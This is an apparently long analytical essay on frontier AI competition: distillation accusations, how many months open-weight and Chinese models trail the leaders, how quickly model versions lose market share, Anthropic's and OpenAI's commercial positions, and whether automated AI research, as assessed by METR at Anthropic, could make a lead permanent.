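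Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The leader has already paid for the experiments that produced those outputs, and the follower can collect them through an ordinary account. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) accuses Chinese developers of large-scale distillation through thousands of fraudulent accounts. It argues that they have stayed close to the frontier through distillation, smuggled chips and rented data centers outside China. Anthropic competes with these developers and wants tighter American export controls, so it has a stake in this explanation.

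The US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, similarly alleged that the Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. He also alleged that Moonshot had access to restricted Nvidia chips.

Distillation works better for staying close than for taking the lead. The follower has to wait until a stronger model is available, and it can copy only what customers can see of that model's output. To get ahead, it must make improvements of its own, which takes compute.

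### How many months the followers trail

Researchers usually measure the gap as the time between a leading closed model first reaching a score and a follower matching it. Epoch AI does this with its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, and lists narrower comparisons in *Open-weight models*. CAISI, the American government's center for testing AI, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) run their own tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports its results. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matches that Chinese model with earlier American ones, and the table gives the resulting gap in months.

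| Date | Source | Models and skill | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, overall | 3 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, overall | 4 |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | 8 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyberattack skills | 4 |
| Mid-2026 | AISI | Recent open-weight models, cyberattack skills | 4–7 |
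| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight models, visual reasoning about furniture assembly | 7 |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, cyberattack skills | 6–7 |

These figures show no clear trend. The overall lag measured by Epoch AI grew by a month between October 2025 and May 2026, while AISI found a smaller gap in cyberattack skills than the 6 to 10 months it had measured through most of 2025.

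The measured gap depends on the test. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, and the questions can leak into training data. A test can also hide a gap when models score near its maximum, as CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 and two American models show.

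| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 95.5% | 96.4% | 97.7% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench) | 41.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| Turning software flaws into attacks (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | 40.7% | 57.2% |

GLM-5.2 scored barely half as much as the American models on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, although its results in the first two rows alone would suggest it had caught up.

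A developer can also trail by only a few months and still face a large gap in ability, because the leaders improve quickly. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses an index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model released only 3.4 months earlier, but by then Claude Fable 5 had reached 60.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, came closest to closing the gap. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. Of 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose and published itself, Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged in *Are Open Models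 Catching Up?* (2026) that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 could do many of the coding tasks that had driven Anthropic's growth.

Kimi K3 did much worse than the strongest American models in tests of cyberattack skills that the British and American governments ran together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that on ExploitBench, the American models took full control of the target program in about 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, the American models reached step 28.5 of 32 on average, while Kimi K3 reached step 17.

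The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain this uneven record. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so a developer that copied Claude's outputs would get many examples of ordinary programming but very few of advanced cyberattacks. The pattern fits the accusation but doesn't prove it, since Moonshot may have put less effort into training Kimi K3 for cyberattacks.

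### Developers with plenty of compute and weaker models

Extra compute does not guarantee a better model. Epoch AI gives both an index score and an estimate of training compute for these three:

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Capabilities index |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

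Grok 4 used nearly eight times as much compute as GPT-5 and 86 times as much as Kimi K2.5, yet all three scored about the same, given the uncertainty in the index. Kimi K2.5 came out more than six months after Grok 4, but at the rate Gundlach and colleagues assume, better methods would have cut the compute needed by less than half in that time. The compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, but even if Grok 4's were five times too high, it would still have used 17 times as much as Kimi K2.5.

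Meta has had ample compute for longer than most of its rivals. At the end of 2025 its AI lab was using nearly as much as Anthropic, and the parent company owned far more. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, which scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index. It matched a Claude model released two months earlier and scored three points below GPT-5.5, which came out two weeks later.

Meta was much further behind by November 2026, when Artificial Analysis gave Meta's Muse Wonder a score of 44, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The score does not cover Muse Wonder Full, a separate version of the model. Meta may have used only a small part of its compute to train Muse Wonder, so the result does not show what the company could do if it put most of its chips into one run.

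The data of Mertens and colleagues, which predate the Muse models, suggest that Meta was already getting less from its compute than OpenAI. Their main equation implies that Meta needed about twice as much compute as OpenAI for the same score, and the version fitted only to the largest models implies about 30 times as much. These estimates are too far apart to establish the size of the gap, but both imply that Meta needed more compute than OpenAI to match its scores.

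### What a shortage of compute costs

A shortage of compute can be measured as a delay. Training compute for notable models has been growing about 4.3-fold a year. If methods also become 2.8 times as efficient each year, the leader's effective compute, which combines the two, grows about 12-fold a year. A follower with the same methods but a tenth of the compute therefore has the effective compute that the leader had about 11 months earlier.

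| Follower's training compute, as a share of the leader's | Expected lag |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2 weeks |
| One half | 3 months |
| One third | 5 months |
| One tenth | 11 months |
| One hundredth | 22 months |

Trailing developers have sometimes caught up faster than these estimates suggest. GPT-5 used about 11 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5, which implies a lag of nearly a year, but Kimi K2.5 almost matched it within six months. Better engineering, distillation and errors in the estimates could all have contributed. Anthropic believes that stopping distillation and closing the gaps in chip controls could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months. It cites an estimate that America would then have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. By the same calculation, that compute advantage alone would give a lead of about a year.

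The lags would be longer if the leaders slowed down. If their effective compute grew only fourfold a year, a follower with a tenth of it would trail by 20 months, although the difference between the two models would not change.

A developer does not need as much compute as its rivals to match their models, and having more is not enough to beat them. But to be the first to reach a new level, a developer has to keep its compute budget growing roughly as fast as the leader's, because copying works only after another developer has reached that level. A small shortfall in one year sets a developer back by weeks or a few months, which better engineering can make up. If its budget stood still for two years while the leader's kept growing at the recent rate, it would be more than a year behind.

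## How quickly does a model lose customers to newer rivals?

The second step in the argument is that a developer with a weaker model loses customers. On a marketplace where switching is easy, a new model's share of sales halves in about three months. But the developer can win the business back with its next model, and large companies rarely drop a supplier completely.

### Half the share gone in twelve weeks

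*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) measures how long models keep their buyers, using sales data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from almost every major developer. OpenRouter's customers mostly build applications and can switch models by editing one line of code. The researchers reconstructed weekly sales, largely from archived copies of OpenRouter's web pages, and linked them to the prices and benchmark scores that Artificial Analysis publishes. The linked data cover 358 model versions from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026.

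A version of a model is one fixed set of trained parameters, sold under its own name. It works as well as it did on the day of its release, so if it loses market share, that is usually because buyers have found something better.

The researchers followed 62 frontier versions, meaning those in the top tenth for capability at launch. Buyers take time to adopt a new model, so they started measuring four weeks after launch. Twelve weeks later, the median frontier version had lost half of its share of the marketplace's revenue. It had lost three quarters after 20 weeks and about 96 percent after a year. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, climbed to 18 percent of paid revenue but had fallen below 1 percent a year after launch.

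### Who takes the lost share

To work out where the lost share went, Zhang and colleagues assumed that versions at least 26 weeks old, with unchanged prices, stay equally attractive in themselves. Any fall in those versions' combined share measures how much the alternatives have improved. By this accounting, newer versions from other developers took 84 percent of the share a frontier version lost in its first year, and newer versions from its own developer took 14 percent. Price cuts on older models accounted for almost none of the loss. Developers seldom cut the price of a model already on sale, and buyers get a better deal mainly when a new one comes out.

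The split between rivals and the developer's own newer versions is less certain than the overall decline. Some buyers may prefer to stay with one developer and move to its latest model. When the researchers allowed for this, the developer's own newer versions accounted for about a third of the loss, and rivals still accounted for 79 percent. These add up to more than 100 percent because the older version also became more attractive in other respects, which offset some of the loss. When the researchers used only versions at least a year old as the fixed point, the rivals' share fell to 53 percent. The split is also based on only 28 frontier versions that were still on sale after a year.

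The timing of releases cannot show how quickly a model loses customers to newer rivals. Rivals at least as good as the four best-selling models that the researchers examined came out more than once every two weeks. On average, a version's share fell by 23 percent in the four weeks after such a release, compared with 21 percent in the rare four-week periods without one. The size of the loss was also unrelated to the new rival's quality. The researchers attribute these results to releases overlapping too much for anyone to separate their effects.

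Losing customers from one model doesn't necessarily hurt a developer, because they may be switching to its newer model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more than 80 percent of the marketplace's paid revenue in early 2025, but lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of Anthropic releasing a new model.

### A formula for the rate of loss

Zhang and colleagues derived a formula for how quickly a version loses share when its price stays the same and its rivals keep improving:

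d = θ × (1 − s) × g

The rate of loss, d, is in log points a year. A version that loses one log point keeps 37 percent of its original share, and one that loses two keeps 14 percent.

- θ is the sensitivity of demand to capability. The researchers estimated it at 2.74 per standard deviation, a unit based on how widely the models on sale differ in capability. Of two otherwise identical models, one that is a standard deviation more capable would sell about 15 times as much.
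- s is the version's own share of the market, so 1 − s is the share held by everything else. Each rival's improvement counts in proportion to that rival's share, and together those shares come to 1 − s. The average frontier version had only 1.6 percent of the market, which makes this term 0.984.
- g is the growth of rivals' capability. The frontier advanced by 1.03 standard deviations a year.

Multiplying the three gives a predicted loss of 2.78 log points a year. A frontier version actually lost 2.56 log points to other products in its first year, according to the accounting described above, which uses neither θ nor g. The formula therefore predicts that a version keeps 6 percent of its share after a year, compared with the measured 8 percent.

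The weakest input is θ, buyers' sensitivity to capability, because it comes from comparing models on sale rather than an experiment. More capable models may also be more reliable or better known, which would make buyers look more sensitive to capability than they are. The estimate barely changed when the researchers adjusted for changes in each developer's reputation, but it fell by 30 percent when they measured capability only with tests of AI agents.

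θ and g convert the lags in the previous section into lost sales. The last column below assumes the two models have the same price and differ only in capability.

| Follower's training compute, as a share of the leader's | Expected lag | Follower's sales, as a share of the leader's |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 weeks | 90% |
| One half | 3 months | 49% |
| One third | 5 months | 31% |
| One tenth | 11 months | 8% |

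Sales fall roughly in proportion to compute. A developer with 10 percent less compute than its rivals trains only a slightly weaker model, but it makes about 10 percent fewer sales because buyers respond strongly to small differences in quality. Whether it then falls further behind depends on how much the lost sales reduce its next compute budget.

### A shrinking share of a growing market

The marketplace's paid revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, so a version whose share fell to a twelfth of its starting level would have brought in the same revenue as before. Among frontier versions still on sale after a year, median revenue was only 8 percent lower than four weeks after launch.

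That figure overstates how well older models hold their revenue, because OpenRouter grew faster than the industry's largest companies did. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the median version's revenue would have fallen by 67 to 78 percent if the market had grown only as fast as the total revenue of OpenAI or Anthropic. Even a developer with steady revenue could be outspent by rivals whose budgets were growing with the market.

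OpenRouter also attracts the customers who switch most easily. Its data leave out large companies with negotiated contracts, which probably switch more slowly. They also leave out the developers' own chatbots. ChatGPT users usually get a new default model when OpenAI releases one, so the old version loses traffic quickly while OpenAI keeps the customer.

### Programmers leave sooner than translators

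The speed of the decline depends heavily on what buyers do with the model.

| Use | Share of classified tokens | Time for a frontier version to lose half its share | Sensitivity to capability (θ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 51% | 9 weeks | 3.0 |
| Technology | 22% | 14 weeks | 2.1 |
| Science | 10% | 15 weeks | 1.7 |
| Finance | 2.5% | 19 weeks | 2.2 |
| Role-play | 10% | 29 weeks | 2.2 |
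| Health | 0.8% | 38 weeks | 1.6 |
| Translation | 0.9% | No decline in the first year | 1.8 |

The formula was right on average across the twelve uses that Zhang and colleagues studied, but it failed for translation, where it predicted that a version would lose half its share in 22 weeks. In 2026, models more than a year old still handled 12 percent of translation tokens, compared with 0.2 percent of programming tokens. Older models may already translate well enough for most purposes, whereas a programming agent that makes fewer mistakes can take on longer jobs.

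A developer that sells mainly to programmers has the most to lose from a weak release, and Anthropic is the clearest example. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, reports that programming and technology made up more than 80 percent of Claude's usage. Claude also accounted for more than 60 percent of spending on programming for most of the period studied, before falling below that level in November 2025.

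About 40 percent of the people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using the same model in the fifth month. Later groups of users left faster. *State of AI* suggests that the early groups stayed because they had found the first model that could do a particular job and had little reason to rebuild their software around another.

Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found in earlier OpenRouter data that some releases mainly attracted new users rather than taking customers from older models. Many applications used several models at once.

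### How long large companies stay

Surveys provide the best evidence on business customers, and they suggest much more loyalty. *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (Tully, Das and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 150 technical leaders at startups and large companies. Only 11 percent of teams had changed provider in the past year, according to National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI*. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) adds that 66 percent had upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used. If 11 percent of customers left every year, a provider would take almost six years to lose half of them.

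But a supplier can keep its customers and still lose market share. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm and Anthropic investor, found in the same survey that business spending on models rose from $3.5 billion in November 2024 to $8.4 billion by mid-2025. If a supplier had started with half of the original spending, kept all of it and won none of the growth, its share would have fallen from 50 percent to 21 percent.

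*The Multi-Lab Enterprise* estimates that OpenAI's share of business spending fell from 50 percent in 2023 to 27 percent in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12 to 40 percent. Companies usually added a second or third developer rather than replacing the one they had, and could then move work between them without reporting a change of provider.

Estimates of the shares differ. EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* describes a survey by a16z, another venture capital firm, of 100 chief information officers at very large companies. The survey found that OpenAI received 56 percent of spending, about twice the other estimate, and that 44 percent of the companies were using Anthropic by December 2025, often alongside OpenAI.

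Part of the cost of switching is technical, because a supplier can store the processed history of a long conversation and charge much less to continue it. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) compared the price of continuing such a conversation on a DeepSeek model with that of moving it to a Qwen model. With a history of 200,000 tokens, moving cost about 26 times as much as staying. Sending the whole history to Qwen was still 44 percent cheaper than sending it afresh to DeepSeek, so staying was cheaper only because of the stored copy, and a customer starting a new conversation would face no such penalty.

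Switching to a new model usually takes effort because customers have to test it and adapt their software. Zhang and colleagues estimate that even buyers on OpenRouter, where switching is easier, take five and a half weeks to complete half of their response to a change in the available models. Large savings can still justify the work. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites the startup Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek.

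According to the same paper, closed models handled about 80 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in mid-2025, although they cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open models cost $0.23. The paper treats this as a sign of switching costs, but OpenRouter is built to make switching easy, so a better explanation is that many buyers will pay much more for a modest gain in capability. That leaves a slightly weaker developer more exposed, since a low price may not keep its customers.

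### What a developer keeps when a version fades

A developer carries its data, methods, infrastructure and partly trained models into its next release. To see how long that advantage lasts, Zhang and colleagues examined 47 releases that clearly improved a developer's position relative to the five leading developers. The gain averaged 0.51 standard deviations in the month of the release, 0.33 after six months and 0.20 after a year. Across several variants of the test, they estimated that a developer's advantage shrinks by roughly 40 to 50 percent a year, compared with 96 percent for a single model version. The extra revenue from such a release did not measurably decline within a year, although that estimate is imprecise.

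Anthropic had the highest revenue of any developer on OpenRouter in 106 of 116 weeks. Each of its models lost customers in turn, but it stayed ahead by releasing new ones. According to the formula, a developer with 27 percent of the market that stopped releasing models would keep about an eighth of its share after a year.

Each version still has to earn money quickly. The researchers estimate that a version with a 60 percent gross margin repays its development cost only if its annualized sales four weeks after launch are about three times that cost. If the training run for GPT-6 Astra cost $1.3 billion, its sales would have had to reach nearly $4 billion a year within a month to cover that run alone. A developer can recover from missing this target with one model, because later models reuse much of the work, but a series of weak models is far more dangerous.

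### Anthropic's slower third quarter

One company-wide test is Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Nolan reports that it grew by 47 percent over the previous quarter, after growing by 144 percent the quarter before. The increase was $5.4 billion, compared with about $6.8 billion a quarter earlier.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models had become less useful in practice relative to its rivals'. People disliked Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, Claude Fable had problems over data retention, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. But Astra is unlikely to explain much of the slowdown, because OpenAI released it in September, the last month of the quarter, and even OpenRouter's buyers would have needed more than five weeks to complete half of their response to it. Disappointment with the Opus models fits the timing better.

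A shortage of compute could also have limited sales. Anthropic bought short-term capacity at a premium that quarter, which a company losing customers would have little reason to do, so demand probably still exceeded what its long-term contracts could supply. But Anthropic may have wanted some of that capacity for research, and it has not published an estimate of the sales it lost for lack of compute.

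Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million. Without them, revenue would have grown about 52 percent, so they account for only a small part of the slowdown. They may still be a sign of stronger competition.

Some observers attribute the slowdown to summer, when customers may use less AI. Anthropic's earlier results can't confirm this, because the company has been growing too fast for a seasonal pattern to be visible. Mowshowitz expects growth to pick up in the fourth quarter, but that wouldn't show whether summer caused the slowdown, because better models or more compute would also increase growth.

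Revenue growth of 144 percent a quarter could not have lasted in any case. Two more quarters at that rate would have taken revenue to $69 billion in the fourth quarter of 2026, six times the second-quarter figure.

The research firm Sacra puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900 percent, which means that customers from a year earlier were together spending about nine times as much as they had then. This figure measures growth in spending better than loyalty, because it would be the same if customers responsible for half the original spending had left and the rest were spending 18 times as much.

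Anthropic's customers are also not necessarily bound by contract. Rolfes, an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, called the company's revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual". Weaker models may well have slowed Anthropic's growth, but its revenue still rose by almost half in one quarter.

### OpenAI's "code red"

OpenAI reacted to a stronger rival while it still led in users. On December 1, 2025, about two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, Sam Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. He called it "a critical time for ChatGPT" and promised that a new reasoning model, which beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's own tests, would come out the following week (Goldman 2025, *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges*). A week before the memo, he had warned staff of "temporary economic headwinds".

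Besides a better model, Altman wanted ChatGPT to be faster, more reliable and more personalized, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly declares ‘code red’* (2025). Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that he delayed work on advertising and AI agents to free up staff. OpenAI thus put off new sources of income to protect its existing product.

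The user figures do not show large numbers of people quickly leaving ChatGPT. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users, while Google reported 650 million monthly users for Gemini in October. A monthly count includes people who don't use the product every week, so ChatGPT's lead was larger than the gap between the two figures. Gemini reached 650 million before Gemini 3 came out, so the new model cannot explain that growth.

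Many people use more than one chatbot, so they can easily switch between them. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of 237 users, two thirds had used ChatGPT in the past six months and nearly half had used Gemini. Of the 21 respondents who had switched to Gemini, 18 had previously relied mainly on ChatGPT. The sample is small and the respondents were unusually interested in technology, but the results suggest why Altman did not wait for user numbers to fall.

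Google could be more patient than OpenAI. In Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said the lab felt no immediate pressure to make "knee-jerk decisions" about making money. OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion in 2026 and depended on investors to cover the loss. At the time of the memo, it was counting on raising another $100 billion. It later raised even more, so investors evidently did not think that losing the lead to Gemini 3 would be fatal.

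## Could automated AI research make a lead permanent?

A developer that has fallen behind has usually been able to catch up with a later model, as long as it could pay for the compute. Automated AI research, the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering behind better AI systems, could change that. The developer with the best model would also have the best automated researcher, and could use it to build an even better model. The gap might then become impossible to close, even if the follower kept its customers and investors.

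### How the loop would work

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three steps. A more capable model can do more research work. That work, combined with computing power for experiments, increases research effort. More effort produces an even more capable model.

Automated AI research needs compute for inference, because the AI researchers are copies of a model, and for experiments to test their ideas. Anthropic describes its compute in its prospectus as "a single, fungible pool", as Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. A developer with such a pool can speed up its research by moving chips away from serving customers, but it then loses revenue that would pay for more chips.

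People are still heavily involved in AI research, although Claude was writing 80 percent of Anthropic's code by mid-2026, according to The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August the company's interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Human attention had become the bottleneck, and even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

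Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes "closing the loop" as a possible next stage in which agents are capable enough to build and train models. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated a more than 60 percent chance that an AI would fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

Mowshowitz calls closing the loop the core business plan in Anthropic's prospectus. Even if Anthropic would lose to its rivals without it, the first developer to close the loop would not necessarily gain a permanent lead. If several developers closed it within a few months of one another, a company that never did could no longer compete, but those that did might still overtake one another.

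### A constant delay can hide a growing gap

Suppose a follower reaches every level of capability three months after the leader. If both developers start to progress twice as fast and the delay stays at three months, the gap in capability grows to what used to take six months of progress. If they progress ten times as fast with the same delay, it grows to what used to take two and a half years.

The gap grows faster if only the leader speeds up. If the leader starts three months ahead and works at double speed for a year, it makes 24 months of progress, measured at the old pace, while the follower makes 12, so the gap grows to 15 months. The follower, at its unchanged pace, then needs 15 months to reach the leader's present level, although the leader was at the follower's level only seven and a half months earlier.

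Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a period in which AI progresses from automating machine learning engineering, at 0 on a capability scale, to surpassing human scientists in every field, at 1. The pace depends on two things:

pace = research productivity × (research compute)^0.5

Research productivity rises tenfold from the start of the scale to the end, because better models do better research. The pace of research depends on the square root of research compute, so halving that compute cuts the pace by only 29 percent. A developer at full speed needs about 15 months for the first half of the scale and three for the second. A follower three months behind when the leader finishes is therefore only halfway along the scale. The 18-month total is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

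In Gan's equation, a follower's lag in time can also shrink while the gap in capability grows. Suppose both developers have the same compute, doubling every six months, but the follower starts three months late. The leader is at 0.04 when the follower starts. When the leader reaches 1, the follower is at 0.71 and finishes about five weeks later. If the follower instead starts at the same time as the leader but with half the research compute, it is at 0.44 when the leader finishes, and it finishes four months later.

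In both cases the follower eventually reaches the end of the scale. The lead would be permanent only if progress continued beyond that point, or if the leader used those weeks or months to do something its rivals could not undo.

### When a lead grows, holds or shrinks

A simple growth equation shows what the outcome depends on. Let A be the efficiency of a developer's methods, meaning how much performance they get from each unit of training compute. Let g be the rate at which A grows:

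g = k × L^a × C^(1 − a) / A^b

L is research labor, C is research compute, k is a constant, and a is the weight of labor relative to compute. The term A^b represents diminishing returns. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further improvement takes more effort.

When people do all the research, better methods don't increase L. When AI does it, they do. If L grows in proportion to A^s, the equation becomes

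g = k × C^(1 − a) × A^m, where m = a × s − b

The exponent m is the boost from better AI researchers minus the drag from harder problems. For two developers with equal compute, a lead grows if m is above zero, holds if m is zero, and shrinks if m is below zero. The table covers the case where their compute stays constant, the leader's methods start out twice as efficient as the follower's, and the follower's methods are initially improving at a rate of one doubling a year.

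| m | Leader's advantage after 2 years | After 3 years | Follower's lag throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.1 times | 5.0 times | 11 months |
| 0 | 2.0 times | 2.0 times | 12 months |
| −0.25 | 1.7 times | 1.6 times | 13 months |

A follower with the same compute repeats the leader's path later, so the time lag between them never changes. Open-weight models have recently trailed the leaders by three to eight months, but even if that lag held steady, the gap in capability could be growing, constant or shrinking.

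Unequal compute changes the result. If m is 0.25 and a is 0.5, a follower whose methods are half as efficient as the leader's needs 1.4 times the leader's research compute to improve as fast, and more to catch up. A company as rich as Google might be able to buy that much. If m is zero, a leader with twice the follower's compute improves 41 percent faster for as long as it keeps that advantage, so its lead grows without limit. If m is −0.25, the same compute advantage produces a lead that levels off when the leader's methods are about four times as efficient as the follower's.

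Nobody has measured m reliably, and it may change over time. If it stayed at 0.25, the leader's methods would become infinitely efficient in just under five years, so m would have to fall before then.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether the loop has started comes from METR, the research group that also tracks the length of tasks AI can complete. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the results.

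METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a speedup near 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave speedups from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

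METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, but researchers at Anthropic saw "signs of life".

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of progress in methods and details of possible bottlenecks. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. METR took no payment, but it needs developers' cooperation for future assessments and noted that criticizing redactions could put that cooperation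 at risk.

Released and unreleased models together point to a continuing acceleration rather than a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone could fit one jump when Claude Mythos arrived and an otherwise unchanged pace. The difference matters because a single jump could come from one good idea that rivals later copy, while a loop in which AI speeds up AI research would produce a continuing acceleration.

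Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in research labor. Capability depends on both methods and training compute, so if compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. If labor and compute contribute equally to research, labor has to rise by the square of that, roughly six- to ninefold. Cotra estimates about tenfold after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about twelvefold, although people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

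### The threshold that Anthropic said it had met

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. According to Cotra, the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the acceleration plausibly comes from automation rather than extra compute or other inputs.

In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". But Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that a private version of the same document called it plausible that the company had exceeded that factor. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the models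 Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

In early November Anthropic warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it announced in an amended prospectus that it had met it. The company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, so it was not saying that its current models had already doubled the pace.

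This does not show that Anthropic is pulling away from its rivals. If Anthropic had progressed at twice the old pace for a year while OpenAI had not sped up, it would have gained on OpenAI by a year of progress at the old pace. Yet the two companies' released models held the top two places on Epoch AI's index in November 2026. OpenAI has probably accelerated too, unless Anthropic's gains are mostly in unreleased models or METR's estimate is too high. When METR included models from all developers, the estimated acceleration fell to a factor of 1.4. METR said this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

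### Whether experiments will hold the loop back

The main economic objection is that automated researchers can't replace the computing power their experiments need. If testing an idea takes 1,000 chips for a week, ten times as many ideas won't produce ten times as many results without more chips. In the strictest version of this view, the scarcest input limits the pace of research, so extra labor doesn't speed it up once compute runs short.

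Davidson thinks the recent acceleration rules out the strictest version of the compute bottleneck, because progress roughly doubled in speed when research labor grew much faster than before but compute did not. A bottleneck could still appear later. The table compares how quickly methods would improve, relative to the old pace, under two assumptions. The middle column shows the pace if AI researchers can partly make up for scarce compute, for example by choosing better experiments, and the pace is the square root of the increase in labor. The last column shows the pace if researchers used to spend a quarter of their time waiting for experiments and AI cannot shorten the wait.

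| Increase in research labor | Pace if labor can partly replace compute | Pace if AI cannot shorten the wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| 100 times | 10 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 4.0 |

The two assumptions give almost the same result for the tenfold increase that Cotra estimates, so the acceleration so far is little help in choosing between them. Their later predictions differ greatly, because under the second the leader soon reaches a limit, and followers that automate later can catch up to the same pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding is the best evidence against an early limit, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

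Davidson also raises the possibility that some of the best methods work only at large scale. If so, researchers could discover them only as fast as training runs grew, no matter how many AI assistants they had.

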